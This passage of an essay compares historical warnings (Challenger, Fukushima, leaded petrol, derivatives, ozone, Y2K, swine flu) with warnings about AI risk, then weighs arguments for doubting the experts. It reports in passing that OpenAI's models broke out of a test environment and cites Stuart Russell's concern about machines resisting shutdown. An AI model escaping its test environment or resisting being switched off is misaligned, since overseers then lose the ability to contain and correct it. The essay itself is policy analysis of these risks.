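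Initial occurrence syndrome explains why people reject some true warnings, but we cannot use it to identify which warnings are true, because people also reject the many false predictions of unprecedented events. A reader commenting on Clarke's essay in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* wrote that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and predict an economic crash in each. A few of the blogs would be right, but nobody should then call him a genius.

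Bayesian Investor's *Book review* raises the same objection from the reviewer's experience as an investor. *Warnings* praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people warn about one company or another, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. He also applied the coefficient to the Madoff case, giving the person who warned a high score, the decision-makers a moderate one, and the warning and the critics low ones. He would therefore have treated a correct warning about an enormous fraud as a fairly low priority. He expected Clarke and Eddy to score the case differently, and such disagreement is a problem for a checklist meant to guide officials.

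Clarke has another test. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and that the experts can't. This test excludes people who refuse to show their evidence. It works less well when there is little data on a danger, because critics may be unable to refute a claim that its author can't support either.

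The cases below include warnings that people heeded and warnings that were wrong. They are still hand-picked, so they can illustrate how a warning fails or succeeds, but not how often either happens.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

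Engineers had objected to the joint for more than eight years, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly when the rocket fired, although the designers had expected it to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest for his branch chief to sign, and investigators never found a reply. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not believe the test proved there was a serious problem.

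Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they accepted the damage, as they did when later flights produced more. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and soot got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back as the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

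On another flight that April, the first ring never sealed and the backup was damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which formally barred flights until somebody had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived the constraint for six launches in a row before Challenger's. On 31 July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, his vice-president for engineering, that a similar failure in one of the main joints would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

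The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers persuaded their managers to recommend against launching below 53°F. The forecast for the morning was 26°F, and NASA officials challenged the recommendation by telephone. The engineers' case had weaknesses. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, they were using the same data that Thiokol had used to support earlier launches, and gas had also leaked on a flight that took off at 75°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later testified that the data were "not totally conclusive". Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which a senior colleague told one of them, Lund, to take off his engineering hat, and they came back in favour of launching.

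Better use of the data would have strengthened the warning. The engineers' charts covered only flights with ring damage, and among those, temperature seemed to matter little. Including the flights without damage would have shown that rings were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty with warmer joints.

The Presidential Commission put much of the blame on poor communication. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the commission thought they would very probably have stopped the launch if they had. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Each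 time the rings suffered unexpected damage, engineers and managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return seemed to confirm the decision. Vaughan called this *the normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because it has not led to disaster.

Vaughan's account explains, as poor communication does not, why Mulloy and his colleagues knew about the damage and still believed there was ample margin. Telling more people might have prevented this launch, but those closest to the problem had already stopped seeing the damage as a warning. According to Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009), Boisjoly gave his memo to the commission and afterwards had to leave Thiokol because colleagues shunned him.

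### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

In July 2002 a Japanese government committee estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-causing earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki led the work. The estimate covered the sea off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared the plant for waves of about 6 metres, and the four oldest reactors stood 10 metres above the sea.

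In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the committee's estimate to the plant and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. That July Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before the company built anything. The next year Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist, told a regulatory panel that the plant's safety review had overlooked a tsunami in 869 that had left sand far inland. The regulator let the review continue. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactor cores melted.

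A seawall would have cost a lot and taken years to build, and a former TEPCO manager told prosecutors that the company feared having to shut the plant down in the meantime. But while the civil engineers deliberated, TEPCO could have taken cheaper measures, such as waterproofing rooms or moving some backup generators uphill.

The strength of the warning is still disputed. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019 because it did not consider the 2002 estimate reliable enough to require a shutdown, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025. In his version for Big Think, Clarke makes the warning sound clearer than it was. He describes someone testifying before the plant was built that a tsunami would one day destroy it, but Okamura intervened almost four decades after the first reactor started.

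Other people in the region did prepare for such a wave. The nuclear plant at Onagawa, closer to the epicentre, survived because decades earlier an engineer at the company that owned it had insisted on building it on higher ground. Commercial interest also cannot explain a similar mistake in the choice of official evacuation sites. Bayesian Investor points out that the tsunami killed people at these sites, and that whoever chose them had less excuse for underestimating the risk than the designers of a power station.

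### Lead in petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy leaded petrol two years later. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General called a conference the following May, where Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, argued that the danger extended to everyone who breathed exhaust fumes. Henderson predicted that the harm would develop so slowly that almost everybody would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

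The government then appointed a committee, which compared garage workers and drivers who had used leaded petrol with others who had not. After about seven months, it found no grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question. Most of the later research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory got its funding from the lead and car industries. Kehoe held that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level. He also held that anyone who disagreed should produce the evidence, but for nearly forty years hardly anyone else was in a position to collect it.

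In 1965 Kehoe's view was challenged by Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had considered the lead in people's blood normal because he found it everywhere, including in people who did not work with the metal. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman and David Gee later recounted this history in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

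The United States had begun to reduce the lead in petrol by then, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to meet new pollution rules. The amount of lead in American children's blood fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 1925, Henderson correctly described how leaded gasoline would cause harm, but he could not measure that harm. The companies that could have paid for the measurements had a financial reason not to. Ethanol also stopped engines from knocking, but General Motors could not profit from it as it could from leaded gasoline. The officials who declined to ban leaded gasoline expected those who warned against it to prove the harm, but did not ensure that anyone independent had the means to do so.

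### Brooksley Born and derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency, a loan or an interest rate. In the 1990s banks traded more and more of them privately, so no regulator knew who owed what to whom. In 1996 Brooksley Born became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small US regulator. Companies and local governments had recently lost large sums on derivatives they did not fully understand, and Born worried that a bigger failure could spread through the financial system.

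In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a paper in which it asked whether the market for over-the-counter derivatives needed more disclosure, record-keeping and capital. The paper proposed no rules. On the same day, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in a joint statement that they had "grave concerns" about the paper. They argued that just raising the question could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts and cause the disruption Born wanted to prevent.

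That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding enormous derivatives positions, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a $3.6 billion rescue by private banks. It was the kind of event Born had described. Congress still barred her agency from acting for six months, and she left in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed a law that kept most of these contracts out of regulators' reach. Eight years later the insurer AIG needed a government rescue because it could not meet its obligations on derivatives tied to mortgages.

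Born's opponents treated her inquiry as a threat to the market rather than ignoring her. They had more political power than she did and believed that sophisticated traders would police each other. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis later called the 2000 law a turning point in the events that led to it. That conclusion goes further than Born did, since she had not predicted a housing collapse, and economists disagree about how much of the crisis was caused by derivatives. She was right that regulators could not see the risk, and starting to examine it, as she requested, would have cost very little.

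### Three warnings that people acted on

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers called this an unproven theory. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays, which already had cheap replacements, but world production of CFCs for other uses kept rising.

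In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years but came to support international limits in 1986. It could make substitutes, but they would sell only if regulation removed the cheaper CFCs. Replacing CFCs became cheap partly because governments had made clear that they would require it.

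The warning about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, came from the people who had invented the technique. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and laboratories largely complied. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

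The US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar conference's proposals on recombinant DNA into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. No epidemic resulted, and some of the biologists later thought they had exaggerated the danger. They may well have been right, but the precautions let the research continue and produce the evidence for relaxing them. Asilomar's organisers also had advantages that most people who issue warnings lack. The field was small, most of its money came from a single agency, and no large company yet depended on the technique.

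The Year 2000 bug arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Specialists had known about the problem for decades. It became a public issue after 1993, when the engineer Peter de Jager published a warning called "Doomsday 2000" in a trade magazine. Companies and governments then spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had invented the danger.

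The Y2K bug was a real fault. Testers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, so anyone who doubted the warning could check it in advance. But once repaired, computers behaved exactly as if they had never had the fault, so the precaution looked unnecessary, as successful precautions always do. Bayesian Investor lists the bug among failed warnings, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency considered it a candidate for a study of unnecessary precautions.

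That does not justify all the spending. Countries such as Italy and Russia started late, did much less and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers, or benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, but their experience suggests that some organisations could have waited and fixed minor faults as they appeared. The warning of serious faults was correct and the predictions of social collapse were probably exaggerated, but people could not tell this from the quiet New Year alone.

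### The swine flu programme and the famine forecasts

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes why health officials took it so seriously. New strains tended to appear in small numbers late in one season and return as an epidemic in the next. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, and another that deadly strains came back after sixty or seventy years. Both theories pointed to around 1977. Every previous new strain had been followed by a major epidemic.

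One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), rejected this because distribution would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses when the pandemic arrived. President Ford met leading experts in March and, after they unanimously supported vaccinating the whole population, asked Congress for $135 million. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On financial grounds alone, a 2% to 4% chance of a similar pandemic was enough to justify the programme, assuming the vaccine would prevent the entire loss.

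Before the injections began, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Some experts who met Ford felt he had already made up his mind. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, with six deaths. The disease seemed to affect one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, and lawsuits roughly doubled that.

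Hansen and Tickner count the 1976 swine flu warning as a false alarm, but they doubt that the decision to vaccinate was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew that March. A weaker point of the decision was that officials treated buying the vaccine and injecting it as a single choice. They could have bought it at once and reviewed the evidence before each stage of its use. Storing the vaccine would have led to more deaths if a pandemic had come quickly. But by autumn there was more evidence about how the virus behaved, and the programme had too much momentum for officials to make good use of that evidence.

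In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed far fewer people. Farmers had begun to plant new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

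Ehrlich's forecast can't be defended, as the Year 2000 bug warnings can, by saying that it helped to prevent what it predicted. Warnings like his may have encouraged governments to support farming and birth control, but he said that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes governments began. He had extended the trends in population and food supply without allowing enough for how people would respond to them. He also favoured a proposal to end food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. If the United States had trusted his forecast enough to end that aid, it could have contributed to the famine he expected.

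### How common false alarms are

Critics of precautionary regulation often claim that it mostly protects people from imaginary dangers. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on late responses to early warnings contained no false alarms. Its editors had invited industry to suggest some, but received no suitable examples. To test the critics' claim for the next volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in health and the environment that somebody had called a false alarm.

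They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and journal articles if there were none. To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed. Their list of all 88 gives these totals:

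| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

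The review is good evidence that people are too quick to call warnings false alarms. More than a quarter of the supposed false alarms were real dangers, including ozone depletion, which American critics were still dismissing in 1994. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some industries deliberately encourage such doubts.

Hansen and Tickner's review is weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. In the main published criticism, *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that the review's criteria label many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

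The definition also excludes many false alarms in the ordinary sense. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. Apart from the 32 uncertain cases, the remaining 32 were either real risks or false positives, and four of them, or one in eight, were false positives. Better evidence on the uncertain cases could change that figure a great deal.

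A more basic limit is that Hansen and Tickner began with complaints about regulation, and nobody has drawn up a similar list of all warnings, true and false. Their count therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. Their sample also contains nothing like AI. It consists mostly of chemicals, foods and medicines, for which scientists can compare exposed and unexposed people.

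### The atomic scientists

People who warn about AI often compare themselves with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he used to quote Robert Oppenheimer to explain why he worked on a dangerous technology. That same year, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The atomic scientists' closest equivalent to today's open letters is the Franck Report of June 1945. James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, wrote it for the Secretary of War.

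The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. Within days, a panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, reported that it saw no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

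With both nuclear weapons and AI, people who built the technology understood it before the public did, warned of a race between rival powers and concluded that one country could not solve the problem alone. Franck and his colleagues were right about how long the American monopoly would last. But a demonstration might not have prevented the arms race, since Stalin already had spies in the project and a programme of his own.

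The differences between the Franck Report and the warnings about AI matter more than the similarities for judging the AI warnings. The Franck group did not have to persuade anyone that an atomic bomb would be destructive, and its uncertain claims were about what governments would do. The central claim about loss of control is about what the machines would do, and researchers disagree about that. A single government owned the bomb and could decide alone whether to use it, while several private companies are competing to develop frontier AI. The physicists wrote in secret and stood to gain nothing from the bomb's success, whereas the heads of AI companies warn in public and profit from the technology they warn about. The Franck Report is therefore a good precedent for experts foreseeing an arms race, but not for their foreseeing a machine escaping human control.

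### Four conditions, and how far AI meets them

The nine technological and scientific warnings above only partly support the common claim that governments act on a warning when the evidence is measurable, a cheap substitute exists, no concentrated interest opposes action and a disaster has already happened. In the table, "cheap remedy" covers inexpensive precautions as well as substitutes.

| Warning | Measurable evidence | Cheap remedy | Concentrated opponent | Earlier disaster | Response |
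|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, but poorly presented | Yes, wait for warmer weather | Managers at NASA and Thiokol | No | Overruled |
| Fukushima | Partly | For some measures | TEPCO | Ancient tsunami | Deferred |
| Leaded petrol | For workers, not for the public until decades later | Ethanol, less profitable | The lead and car industries | Deaths at a refinery | Rejected for fifty years |
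| Derivatives | Little, as nobody collected it | Yes, disclosure | Banks and senior officials | Near-collapse of a fund | Rejected |
| CFCs | Yes, from 1985 | Increasingly | Chemical companies, until 1986 | No, but a visible ozone hole | Heeded |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, containment | No | No | Heeded |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes | No | No | No | Heeded |
| Swine flu | One small outbreak | Vaccine | No | Pandemic of 1918 | Heeded, but false |
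| Famine | Trends only | No | No | Earlier famines | Partly heeded, but wrong |

Earlier disasters made less difference than one might expect. People had died from tetraethyl lead before the government allowed it back on sale, and Congress restrained Born a few weeks after the kind of crisis she had feared. The biologists at Asilomar acted without any accident. Cost was not decisive either, since the world's computers were repaired but the launch was not postponed, which would have cost far less. The clearest difference is that all four rejected or deferred warnings faced an opponent with power over the decision, while the warnings people acted on faced none or, with CFCs, one that changed sides. But officials also acted readily on swine flu, which had no organised opponent and turned out to be a false alarm, so the absence of an opponent makes action easier whether or not the warning is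 true.

AI meets the first condition in part. Researchers can measure what models can do, and OpenAI has disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment, a kind of evidence that did not exist in 2023. But nobody can measure the probability of losing control of a much more capable system. As with the eroded O-rings, a small incident that ends without serious harm may show that the safeguards have some margin, or it may teach people to tolerate failures they once considered unacceptable. One practical check is whether a company decides before an incident what would make it stop, and keeps to that limit afterwards.

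Some of the demands can be met cheaply. Incident reporting resembles the disclosure that Born asked about, and outside evaluation costs little compared with building a model. There is no comparably cheap way to meet the demand for a halt to superintelligence. Narrower AI systems could deliver some of the same benefits, in medicine for instance, but a company or country that accepted them would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Changing the coolant in refrigerators required no such trust, because a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold and its owner loses nothing if the neighbour keeps an old one.

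Opposition to regulating AI is concentrated in the few very large companies that build frontier AI and lobby over its rules. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, several of these companies' leaders say publicly that the danger is real and that development should slow down. DuPont is a more hopeful comparison, because it accepted limits on CFCs once all its competitors would face them too. But DuPont had a replacement to sell, whereas the AI companies would be limiting their main product.

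No AI disaster has occurred on the scale that the warnings describe. Governments may therefore dismiss the warnings because nothing similar has happened before, a bias called initial occurrence syndrome, although the lack of a precedent is also a legitimate reason to ask for stronger evidence. The history of lead and derivatives gives little assurance that governments will act even after an accident.

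## Reasons for doubting the experts who warn about AI

Governments have no AI disaster to learn from, so they depend heavily on experts' advice, and critics argue that these experts deserve less trust than they get. Some critics say that the experts who warn about AI profit from the alarm. Others say that scientists disagree too much to be relied on, or that people who build AI have no special skill at predicting its effects on the world. These arguments are all about the experts, so even a sound one would only remove a reason to believe in the danger and would not change the evidence about AI itself.

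### The companies' interest in alarm

The argument from interest runs as follows:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that their products could end the world.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true.
3. A statement that someone would make either way tells us nothing.
4. Governments should therefore give the companies' warnings no weight.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, that such warnings might benefit AI companies in two ways. He argued that they work as advertising, because a technology that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, and businesses and governments may hurry to adopt it for fear of falling behind. Acting on the warnings would also cost companies less than correcting biased systems or cutting their energy use, since Calo expected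 action on extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He still thought most of the signatories were sincere.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, whose executives agreed in 1953 to hold off regulation by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future dangers to make documented ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

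AI companies may also gain from warnings through *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. A large company can easily afford a licence that would keep a small one out of the market.

The companies' conduct since then fits this account only in part. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Calo himself notes that Altman threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers, the opposite of what a company trying to shut out small rivals would want. The European record is more mixed. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act after the warnings of 2023, so talk of extinction did not stop them from regulating. But the duties they later postponed were those on everyday uses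 of AI. This fits the pattern Kayser-Bril complains of, although the official reason was that technical standards were late.

Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused. This may be hypocrisy, though a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, quoted by Common Dreams, says developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. At least one executive warned of the danger before he had AI products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

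If AI companies would warn of danger whether or not it was real, their warnings are not evidence either way. A government should then keep its existing estimate of the risk, not lower it. Critics who treat the companies' profits as a sign that the danger is invented claim more than their argument supports.

### People who paid a price

Many people who warn about AI have no financial interest in doing so, which is the best reply to the argument that the warnings are self-interested. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says that some of the British politicians she met in 2024 and 2025 suspected chief executives of exaggerating to attract investment. She was working for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation. She considered the suspicion fair, but answered that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave the same warning,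 and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75 and also cited his age as a reason, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months at Anthropic, before the six months employees must stay to own any of their shares.

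Coxon's resignation is what economists call a *costly signal*, an act that would make little sense for someone who did not mean what they said. It is good evidence that he was not trying to raise Anthropic's value. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, which some people would consider a reward. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, but he has suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably make those shares worth less.

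What Coxon gave up is much stronger evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. Paul Berg was sincere when he postponed a promising experiment in the 1970s, but some of his colleagues later thought they had exaggerated the danger. Coxon's resignation is also not evidence of specific misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the race would push it to do so later.

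One of his claims was about what his colleagues believed, which they can confirm directly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that plenty of researchers think their work could kill everyone, and said his job had been to think about how to prevent that, as reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

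The experts who warn about AI may not be typical of the industry. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

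A broader survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If the industry as a whole profited from fear, one might expect its employees to encourage it. But the survey took place in 2024 and covered companies of every kind, most of which have nothing to gain from a reputation for building dangerous machines.

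### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

People who deny the danger can have money at stake too. An investor in AI loses money if governments slow the technology down, and a company that wants to avoid rules has a reason to call the warnings science fiction. Anyone who doubts Dario Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should be equally skeptical of executives and investors who find the danger absurd.

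In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with a billion dollars from a few rich donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a small circle in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good. The circle includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement against AI risk is "a top down one".

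Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, replied that it supports technological progress and that people across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the organisations are more fragmented than Sacks suggests. He added that most people fear things the donors rarely talk about, such as cheating and job losses, and that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people worry about it.

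Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States said AI does more good than harm. An Ipsos poll published in January 2022 had found almost the same gap, 78% against 35%, before ChatGPT existed and before most of the public campaigning about extinction.

His charge is more convincing as a reason to discount the number of people giving warnings. If one foundation funds twenty organisations that issue the same warning, a government should not count it as twenty independent warnings. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has also received money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but he was a leading researcher long before he had those donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, so the funding is not simply a case of campaigners opposing industry. Some critics describe the warnings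 as advertising for AI companies and others describe them as propaganda against those companies, and both groups are partly talking about the same people.

### What the scientists disagree about

The argument from disagreement rests on the sensible rule that people who cannot judge a scientific question themselves should defer to experts only when most of them agree. AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, so by this rule outsiders may set the warnings aside.

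Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of research, but only Bengio and Hinton now warn of extinction. Hinton argues that copies of a digital system can share whatever one of them learns, so together they could know far more than any person, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio worries most about agency, the ability of systems to act in the world as well as answer questions. Stuart Russell worries about machines that pursue a fixed objective and so have a reason to resist being switched off.

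LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and do not understand the physical world. He also says that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build future systems with objectives and limits that keep them obedient. The psychologist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but does not dismiss the danger. He signed the 2023 pause letter and has asked Congress for regulation.

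Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, even ones that work well. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people would therefore have time to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without permission.

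These positions conflict less directly than they seem to in public arguments. If LeCun is right about language models, researchers still have to find out whether whatever replaces them will be safe, and he is trying to build the replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hinton about society at least as much as about machines. Professional forecasters are also split on society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agree that faster progress raises the risk, but some expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population.

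The people who warn also disagree with one another. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two of the highest estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Hinton says 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate". Part of this gap comes from the different periods and assumptions, so the figures alone don't show how far the three disagree.

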